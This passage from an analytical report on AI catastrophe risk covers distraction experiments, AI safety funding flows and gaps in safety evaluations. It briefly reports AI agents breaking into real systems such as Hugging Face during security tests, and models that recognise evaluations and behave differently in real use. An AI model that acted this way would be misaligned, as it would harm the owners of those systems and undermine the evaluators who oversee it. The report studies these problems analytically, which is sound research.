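These incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. Even someone who expects no catastrophe could expect accidents when companies test systems that are good at hacking. If the incidents were only 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, a 5% estimate of the risk should rise to 5.9%. If they were five times as likely, it should rise to 21%. People who agree about every detail of the incidents can still disagree about this ratio, and therefore about how alarmed to be.

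The details should affect the ratio, though. If a model mistakes a real network for a simulated one, its actions are only limited evidence of what it would do knowingly. It is more worrying if the model carries on despite clear signs that the network is real, because the same recklessness could matter outside a test.

Several incidents are better evidence than several articles about one incident, but they are not fully independent. Companies train their models in similar ways and may make similar mistakes when setting up tests. After one incident is disclosed, they have more reason to search their records for others. If the first incident doubles the odds and the second multiplies them by only 1.2, an estimate of 5% rises to 11%. If each incident doubled the odds, it would rise to 17%.

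The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time but did enormous damage to the nuclear industry. Slovic argued that people saw it as a sign that engineers did not understand reactors well enough to prevent something worse. People can learn more about risk from a small accident in an unfamiliar technology than from one more car crash, so a strong public reaction to it need not be an availability error.

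### Do extinction headlines crowd out present harms?

Many critics worry less about whether extinction is likely than about what people neglect while discussing it. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a position that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The committee thought catastrophic risks less likely than cyberattacks or disinformation, but did not rule them out. The paper argues that rich countries' fears about the future can hide harms that people in poorer countries already suffer, such as misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

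Talk of extinction can distract from other harms only if it uses up something limited, such as people's concern, newspaper space or parliamentary time, that would otherwise have gone to those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a version of this argument in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the fear. It also asks why more investment would have to distract anyone, but accepts that technology executives could distract people by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

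*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of whether people's concern is limited in this way. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

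Participants in each experiment fell into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much impact they would have.

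The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with reading no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
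| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing an existential disaster, but they did not generally become less worried about immediate harms. Three of the four rows show increases throughout, including both rows about AI's capabilities. This fits the idea that one frightening story about a technology makes its other dangers seem more credible.

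The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which is what the critics would predict. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051). The third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate more statements, showed a small increase instead. The published figures imply a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 points for that change. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The data therefore rule out a large distraction effect on readers' concern, but not a very small one.

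Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. They rated the two as having roughly equal impact, which is odd if existential harm means the end of humanity. Many may not have pictured everyone dying, or the scale, which stopped at ten, may have been too short to show the difference.

### What the experiments leave open

The participants read five headlines once, which is very different from watching weeks of television coverage. They answered soon afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the effects fade or build up. The experiments also took place two years before extinction became a mass news story, and people who have heard the argument many times may react differently or not at all.

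A more basic problem is that participants could rate both kinds of danger highly without giving anything up. An editor with one reporter can't send her to two places at once, and a ministry can't spend the same money twice. Institutions may therefore neglect one danger even if the public worries about both. Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems, in the University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

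*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but describes the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as unsettled. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

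Some critics have changed their minds even about institutions. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who said he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He thought that neither individual opinions nor the coalitions that lobby governments had suffered. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite their reluctance to cooperate. This is an informed observer's judgment, not a measurement, but it carries some weight because he had previously believed the opposite.

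A reader who commented on the same article pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion doesn't cover the reverse effect, in which attention to present harms reduces concern about extinction. That could happen if people decide that biased software is the "real" problem with AI and dismiss its other risks.

A later test suggests that campaigners may gain more by talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They believe that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or seek to influence policy, so they have a practical interest in the result. They also wrote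 that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement. Ten months later, Coxon's announcement showed how quickly such a warning could spread, though not whether the attention would last.

Researchers can use the extinction coverage of September 2026 to test for crowding out in newsrooms if they count articles as well as measure each topic's share of coverage. Suppose news outlets publish 1,000 articles a month about AI harms, 300 of them about jobs, and then add 1,000 about extinction. The share about jobs falls from 30% to 15%, even though outlets still publish 300 articles about them. If that number drops to 150, the extinction stories may have displaced the jobs stories, and critics would have the evidence that the headline experiments could not provide.

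## Does news attention steer safety funding?

The biggest donors to AI safety chose their priorities years before AI catastrophe became a major news story, and their giving had already risen steeply by August 2026, just before the wave of extinction headlines. News coverage therefore explains little about where their money goes, though it may have influenced political donations more that autumn. Whether such influence distorts funding depends on where the money should go.

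### Where the next dollar does the most good

A donor who wants to prevent as much harm as possible should give the next dollar to the work that removes the most expected harm, which isn't always work on the likeliest risk. Suppose two catastrophes would each kill a million people, and one has a 10% chance of happening while the other has a 2% chance. If $10 million cuts the 10% risk by a thousandth, the risk falls by 0.01 percentage points, which prevents 100 expected deaths. If the same sum cuts the 2% risk by a twentieth, the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents 1,000 expected deaths. The donor should therefore fund work on the less likely catastrophe, where preventing each expected death costs $10,000 instead of $100,000.

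Returns usually fall as spending rises, because donors tend to fund the most promising projects first. Suppose each doubling of spending on a risk removes a fixed fraction *a* of its original probability *p*. If donors already spend *S*, an extra dollar reduces the probability by an amount proportional to *ap*/*S*. For equally severe risks, the best division of money makes *ap*/*S* the same for each, which means spending in proportion to *a* × *p*. Following the advice in ISO 31000 to spread effort in proportion to likelihood times impact produces the same division only if *a* is the same for every risk. No reliable estimates of *a* exist for AI catastrophes, so a donor who departs from the expert ranking isn't necessarily making a mistake.

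The Survival and Flourishing Fund builds estimates of marginal value into its grantmaking. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that twelve evaluators specified how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. The donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, chose how much to defer to each evaluator, and software turned these inputs into grants. The evaluators' figures are still guesses, but the value of an additional dollar is the right quantity to estimate when deciding what to fund.

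### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The organization expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

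The other figures in the table come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Main interests within AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | Over $1B | Technical safety, security, building the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Policy, research, digital sentience |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
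| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Mostly existential risk |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Academic research |

These six funders gave about $490 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.75 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are rough. The bulletin estimated Longview's 2026 total by doubling its growth in the first half of the year, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another. The bulletin puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400 million because it counted the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds instead of using the foundation's own total.

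Government programmes are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million programme, about a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026 alone. The £27 million is not all public money, since OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners.

The totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. That sum could be large, since many alignment researchers work at these companies, but the companies don't publish safety budgets broken down by risk. The totals also omit foundation grants for work on jobs, privacy or discrimination that the foundations don't call AI safety, so they can't show whether philanthropy as a whole neglects those harms.

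### Which risks get the money?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its grantees and grant amounts, so its giving is the easiest to sort by cause. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigned each of 89 organisations to one or two causes, based mainly on their websites and recent work.

| Cause | Best estimate | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4M | $28.2M–30.6M | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6M | $2.3M–2.9M | 7% |
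| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.2M | $0.03M–0.3M | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $2.1M | $1.3M–2.9M | 6% |

Dividing the AI money further is hard because nearly all the grants are for "general support". Eight organisations received at least $1 million each, about a third of the total. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, clearly belongs under biological weapons, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) belongs under loss of control. But the AI Futures Project publishes forecasts and the AI Policy Institute polls voters, which could both be relevant to almost any AI risk.

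The names of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's "Freedom" and "Fairness" tracks are a poor guide to which grants address concentration of power and discrimination. Applicants who asked for consideration in one or both tracks received $15.4 million, or 45% of the total, but the fund says evaluators often crossed the boundaries between tracks. For example, Freedom evaluators recommended $1.56 million of the $1.61 million that went to MIRI.

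Coefficient's published totals separate biosecurity from AI but don't divide the AI money by risk. The foundation spent $5.60 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity in 2024 and $5.40 in 2025, while both budgets doubled. Its call for AI governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, lists types of work, such as law, policy and international coordination, rather than types of catastrophe.

About $240 million of the $308 million in individual grants that Coefficient Giving highlighted went to alignment and control. This was made up of $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $10 million for an institute that will bring mathematicians into AI safety. Highlighted grants aren't a random sample, but the Resolution grant is the foundation's largest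 ever for AI safety. All 60 of the UK institute's grants are also for alignment.

### Concentration of power and infrastructure

Alignment gets this money although experts in the MIT Delphi study thought misalignment about as likely to cause catastrophe as concentration of power (17% and 18%). The bulletin doesn't list concentration of power as a main interest of any of the six funders. However, some of Tallinn's priorities, such as liability laws and committees that could veto AI projects, would restrain powerful companies, and Macroscopic has a separate programme on reason and democracy. Judging by name, the closest match among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees is the AI & Democracy Foundation, which received $195,000, less than 1% of the total. Other grantees surely do relevant work, so this figure is a minimum.

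Suppose alignment gets ten times as much money as work on concentration of power. If the two catastrophes are equally severe, the rule above justifies this only if doubling the spending on alignment removes more than ten times as large a fraction of the risk as doubling the spending on concentration of power. That is possible, because money can buy experiments and computing power for alignment researchers, while limiting the power of companies or governments requires winning political fights against them. But the best projects in a neglected field may still be unfunded, which is a reason to expect the opposite.

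Severity probably better explains the emphasis on alignment. Many of these donors care most about extinction, and specialists in the 2021 survey of existential scenarios attributed about half of the probability to misaligned AI. The grants match that ranking better than the Delphi study's, and much better than they match the news from 2022 to 2024, which was mostly about more ordinary harms.

Agreement between donors and specialists is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the donors pay many of the specialists and fund some of the forecasts and data that others use to judge the risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $750,000 for the forecasting site Metaculus, and Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI.

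Infrastructure failure is even harder to find in the grants, although LEAP's forecasters ranked it joint first among the causes of smaller AI disasters. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, the word "infrastructure" appears only in the name of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. General support grants cover some relevant research without naming it, such as the $756,000 for GovAI, which has studied cyberattacks on the American power grid. Donors may also have good reason to leave this risk to others. Power companies and hospitals already lose money when their systems fail, so a charitable dollar may add little to what they spend on reliability.

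### The priorities came before the headlines

The largest AI safety funders and the movement around them clearly existed before ChatGPT, which suggests that news coverage did not set donors' priorities. The first big wave of extinction headlines came in 2023, including a June TIME cover, described by Freethink, that announced "THE END OF HUMANITY". MIRI dates from 2000, the Long-Term Future Fund (a small grantmaker in the bulletin) from 2017, Longview from 2018, and both Macroscopic's predecessor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund from 2019. These organisations may not all have begun with AI.

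Two newer funders account for little of the money. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Manifund both started in 2023, the year of the first headlines. Together they gave roughly $16 million in 2025, about 3% of the total. The OpenAI Foundation is also new and much bigger, but its money comes from a large stake in OpenAI.

The growth in giving also doesn't match the news coverage well. Coefficient more than doubled its AI commitments in 2025, when extinction was probably still a minor topic in the news. It then committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, so coverage of his resignation can't have caused the August grants.

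An earlier incident could have contributed to them. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate. Coefficient can also act quickly. It approved the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. But a donor who responds to such an incident may be responding to the evidence rather than the publicity, and we can't tell which from funding totals.

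The funders' stated reasons don't mention public attention. Coefficient Giving cites faster AI progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and the prospect of new donors, whose money a larger field could use well. It says it aims for progress on "the most important and neglected problems". Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to start new safety organisations, likewise appeals to problems "that no one owns". The UK AI Security Institute judged more than 800 applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. These explanations are only modest evidence that news attention doesn't steer funding, because few foundations would admit that it influenced them.

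Giving to causes unrelated to AI is a better test. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell, which specialises in global health, from $175 million to $1 billion, 5.7 times the original plan. Its AI commitments were on course to reach about 2.9 times their 2025 level. Stories about rogue AI are unlikely to make a foundation spend more on global health, but an expected rise in charitable funding would explain growth in both.

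AI also gained a larger share of the money in 2025, which wealth alone doesn't explain. Coefficient Giving says its total giving rose by more than 50% that year, while its AI commitments rose by 109%. The foundation's belief that powerful AI may arrive soon explains that shift better than news coverage does.

### Money from AI companies

Much of the new money depends on the value of the companies whose products worry the donors. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Only part of that money would go to AI safety. Anthropic had gone public by late November, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its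 shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

A fall in share prices could therefore affect safety budgets more than a quiet year in the news would. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value or revenue, say 80%, within two years. One person he consulted relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn were also heavily exposed to AI. Another commenter thought such a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding could be worth less in a world where AI had stalled.

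Donors who own shares in AI companies have a financial reason to prefer technical research on safer systems to campaigns that would limit the companies' power. This could influence which risks they address, independently of news coverage. The grant lists are equally consistent with this motive and with an honest belief that alignment is the more important problem.

### Did giving change after September?

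Annual totals for 2026 are not yet available, and a single date can make a project look like a response to news that broke after it was planned. Project Tailwind's website was online by 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, so Coefficient must have planned the project before the resignation.

An effect is most likely to appear in political donations. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) shows that Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, was already discussing the resignation on 9 September. Five weeks later, Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reported on AI safety groups' spending in the midterm elections. Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) described safety groups as a major funding force. The groups' opponent, Leading the Future, had started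 with more than $100 million from investors and an OpenAI co-founder to discourage AI regulation, but reported no new donations in the third quarter.

Political money always rises just before an election, so the timing alone doesn't show that news coverage increased donations. The September coverage also can't be the main cause of Leading the Future's problems, because 69 of the quarter's 92 days came before Coxon resigned. Campaign finance records include donation dates, so researchers could check whether gifts to AI safety groups changed more after 8 September than gifts to groups that campaign on other subjects.

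News coverage could increase these donations without misleading donors. When voters are worried about AI, a dollar spent on a candidate who supports safety laws may change more votes than it would in a quiet year. A donor who followed the marginal-value rule might therefore give more to politics after a wave of headlines, even if their estimate of the risk hadn't changed.

### Did donors pay for the headlines?

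Some critics think funding influences news coverage, rather than the other way round. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued in Freethink that Moskovitz, Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried were responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk. She thinks journalists should tell readers who pays the people they quote. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI with $1 billion.

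Weiss-Blatt's figure of more than $1 billion covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, so much of it presumably paid for research rather than publicity. Sacks also cited polls in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, but the two countries differ in too many ways for this to show the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better reply when he pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. News coverage fits his argument, since existential risk appeared in only about 7% of articles that reported AI harms up to 2024. If the donors were trying to buy extinction headlines in those years, they got few.

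Some AI safety funders have helped pay for journalists. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes fellowships from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed reporters at TIME, Bloomberg, NBC News and other outlets. The center's backers include Coefficient and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. After a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against its nonprofit critics, OpenAI complained that one of those critics had helped fund the fellowship. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

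Tarbell replied that its fellows and their editors have complete control over what they publish. It also says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. That answers the charge that donors dictate stories, but donors can also influence coverage by paying for more reporters on one subject.

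The dates fit donors responding to attention at least as well as donors creating it. Tarbell started in 2022, but the $999,000 grant recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* came in September 2023, three months after TIME's cover. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $783,000 in 2025. Tani (2026) reported Tarbell's largest plan in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* on 4 October 2026, almost four weeks after Coxon resigned. That $10 million would pay about 80 reporters $100,000 a year each until the end of 2027. This is little money for AI philanthropy but a lot for AI journalism, so the criticism may apply more to future coverage than to past coverage.

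News outlets also had commercial reasons to publish alarming stories. According to Freethink, a Guardian journalist said an article on AI's worst-case scenarios attracted five times as many readers as one on its best-case scenarios. A Financial Times essay about "God-like AI" was the site's most-read story on the day it appeared.

Donors may have had more influence through the people journalists quote. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claimed in 2024 that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced leaders at at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He had an interest in making the forum sound important, but others have also noticed the connection. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* observes that rationalists and effective altruists are common among both the people building AI and the people warning about it. Tallinn's fund recommended $1.3 million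 for Habryka's organisation in 2025. Donors could therefore have helped spread the beliefs that later made news when AI researchers expressed them, without paying for any articles. This history is relevant to how independent the researchers' opinions are, but it doesn't make their warnings false.

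## Do safety evaluations test the risks that experts rank highest?

AI companies test their models for most of the leading risks that a single model can create, such as helping people build weapons or attack computers. Their main test categories leave out concentration of power and competition between developers, although experts thought these almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as the leading single-model risks. The most popular public benchmarks cover even less, and mainly test whether a model gets facts right and treats groups of people fairly. This pattern has more to do with which risks researchers can measure by examining one model than with news coverage, which explains little of it.

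### What counts as an evaluation

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, which lets researchers compare models. Many benchmarks are public, so anyone can run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples ranging from multiple-choice questions to office work in simulated workplaces.

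The same report describes harmful-capability evaluations, which check a model for dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Companies and governments partly rely on these tests when deciding whether to release a model. Outside specialists run some of them for the companies, often confidentially.

Developers welcome a high score on a mathematics benchmark, but a high score on a test of hacking skills is a warning, and they may respond by adding safeguards or limiting access. Neither score gives the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well others could defend themselves.

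### 194,955 benchmark questions

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well popular benchmarks match the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. The code lists 13 capabilities, such as planning far ahead, and nine tendencies, such as making up facts, that can contribute to large-scale risks.

The researchers searched public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks those companies used. They excluded tests of pure coding or mathematics, picked five of the rest and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to label all 194,955 questions with the capabilities and tendencies they tested, allowing several labels per question.

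The table shows the percentage of each benchmark's questions that received the three most common labels, calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Subject | Hallucination | Unreliable performance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | Exams in 57 subjects | 76.6% | 24.0% | 1.2% |
| BBQ | 58,492 | Social bias | 6.9% | 1.4% | 92.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Everyday reasoning | 83.0% | 6.9% | 1.6% |
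| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | Difficult reasoning | 35.8% | 73.3% | 0.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Expert knowledge | 74.1% | 74.2% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | Common falsehoods | 93.4% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Average of the six | – | – | 61.6% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| All questions pooled | 194,955 | – | 53.7% | 18.6% | 28.9% |

One version of the paper reports that 53.7% of questions concern hallucination (making up facts) and 28.9% concern bias. The current version gives 61.6% for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. Both pairs come from essentially the same counts, but the first gives percentages of all the questions pooled together, while the second averages the percentages from each of the six benchmarks.

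Bias falls from second place to third in the average because nearly all the bias questions come from BBQ, which supplies 30% of the questions but is only one of six benchmarks. The averages better describe a typical benchmark. Counting every question equally would give MMLU 146 times the weight of TruthfulQA, regardless of their importance to safety.

No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, or whether it tends to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. Five questions were about autonomy, 31 about offensive cyber skills, and 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

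### How far to trust the count

Prandi and colleagues also combined the labels into broad risks, but these totals are less reliable. They report that 88.2% of questions were relevant to harmful manipulation, but this includes every question about hallucination or bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concerned persuasion or deception directly. They report that 844 questions, or 0.4%, were relevant to loss of control. Most of these came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories, so 0.4% overstates the share that tested for loss of control.

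The 1.7% for weapons of mass destruction is also odd. More than half of it consists of 1,852 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that Gemini labelled as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Exactly 1,852 questions from the same exam received the hallucination label. An academic exam would be unlikely to devote three-quarters of its questions to harmful behaviour, so a labelling error seems likely.

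The researchers checked Gemini against human experts on 597 questions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. These scores are good, but they mostly reflect the common labels. If Gemini's own counts are right, a sample of that size would contain about 0.1 questions on offensive cyber skills on average, so the check could hardly measure Gemini's accuracy on the rarest subjects. The zeros are still believable, because an exam question is a poor way to find out whether a model would hide its actions from a supervisor.

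The choice of benchmarks matters more than the labelling. The developers' documents also listed a test called SecureBio, used by OpenAI and Anthropic, but Prandi and colleagues left it out of the six benchmarks they studied. A study that included it would presumably have found more than 17 questions about weapons. Their results apply to popular general-purpose benchmarks, and finding no questions about a danger in these doesn't mean that nobody tests for it. The researchers acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from outside specialists, but object that regulators and the public can't use tests they never see.

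The focus on hallucination may also be less misguided than Prandi and colleagues suggest. Experts in the Delphi study ranked false information among the five most severe risks, and hallucination is an obvious source of it. But most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as hallucination. These questions measure a model's factual accuracy but provide little evidence about what happens when millions of people act on its mistakes.

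### Specialised benchmarks

More specialised public tests fill some of the gaps. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission, called cybersecurity testing "quite mature", with an industry-wide set of tests from Meta. Tests for biological and chemical weapons were under development, and those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI system tries to talk another AI system into handing over money. It is unclear whether this predicts how well the system would persuade a person.

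Vanschoren's main example for loss of control is the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, given as the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes on its own in half of its attempts. A system with a long time horizon can do a lot without help, which would make loss of control more dangerous. But the measure doesn't show whether the system would disobey.

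Benchmark coverage has improved since. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examines 40 benchmarks for AI systems that act on their own, and finds that most of its risk categories now have at least one benchmark. Nine of the benchmarks focus on safety when several agents interact, a subject that had no questions in Bench-2-CoP. None of the benchmarks tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises a long record of its own work to save space.

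Having more benchmarks doesn't guarantee that they measure risk well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 used prepared prompts to test for known problems, and only two looked for unanticipated dangers. Pass rates or similar yes-or-no results were the main or only measure in 166. Just 36 graded harm by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A benchmark that counts an insult and a recipe for a weapon as one failure each can't rank dangers by expected harm, which is what risk managers try to do.

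Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often users make the request in real life. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. It failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But users asked for sexual content far more often, in 5.93% of real queries compared with 0.05% for self-harm. The formula gives one failure in about 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in about 110 for sexual content, a difference of around 800 times. (The paper prints a lower rate for sexual content that doesn't match its own formula.)

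This correction also needs to account for severity, because one harmful answer about suicide can matter more than many explicit stories. Weighting by frequency alone would be especially misleading for catastrophes. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help causing a pandemic, so biological weapons would look like the least important thing to test.

### What companies and governments test

Company tests focus on the subjects that popular benchmarks miss. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In July 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a report on the model and its testing. The company treated all three versions of the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. None reached that level in self-improvement.

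Anthropic has similar priorities. In June 2026, it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked tasks in "high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity". Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. The card for a later pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists four cyber evaluations, and Anthropic called the two models' cyber capabilities its strongest so far.

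Anthropic also tests for misalignment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic said it had judged Fable 5 to pose "very low alignment risk" and had found no new concerns about Opus 5. After models entered real computer systems during tests that summer, Anthropic mentioned "increased uncertainty" in the card for the 5.1 models.

Misalignment is harder to test for than skill. A model that succeeds at a hacking task certainly has the skill, but a misaligned model may behave well only during the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use.

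Government institutes also publish some of their tools. The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect, open software for running evaluations. Vanschoren says it includes tests of cybersecurity and safeguards.

Prandi and colleagues concluded that developers were "flying blind" about emerging dangerous abilities. That is too strong if it refers to everything developers do, since their six benchmarks had no questions about AI self-improvement, but OpenAI makes it one of its three main categories. Their complaint about public evidence is better supported, because outsiders can't use a company's private test to compare its models with a rival's.

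### The leading risks and their tests

The next table compares these tests with the leading risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The percentages are the experts' average estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. "None identified" means the reviews and company documents discussed here don't describe a test for the risk, though one may exist elsewhere.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | Public benchmark | Company test |
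|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Yes, strongest for cyber skills | Yes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | Yes, less developed for weapons | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | None identified | None identified |
| Misalignment | About 17% | Yes, at an early stage | Yes |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | None identified | None identified |
| Governance failure | About 14% | None identified | None identified |
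| False information | 12.8% | Yes, many | Yes, often with public benchmarks |

The two risks with the highest estimates both have tests, but among the other risks, the experts' ranking doesn't predict which ones have tests. False information has the lowest estimate in the table and probably the most test questions, while power centralisation, in third place, has no identified test. The table also doesn't measure the quality of the tests, so a weak test of misalignment and a good test of hacking both count as "yes".

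### Risks that no single model has

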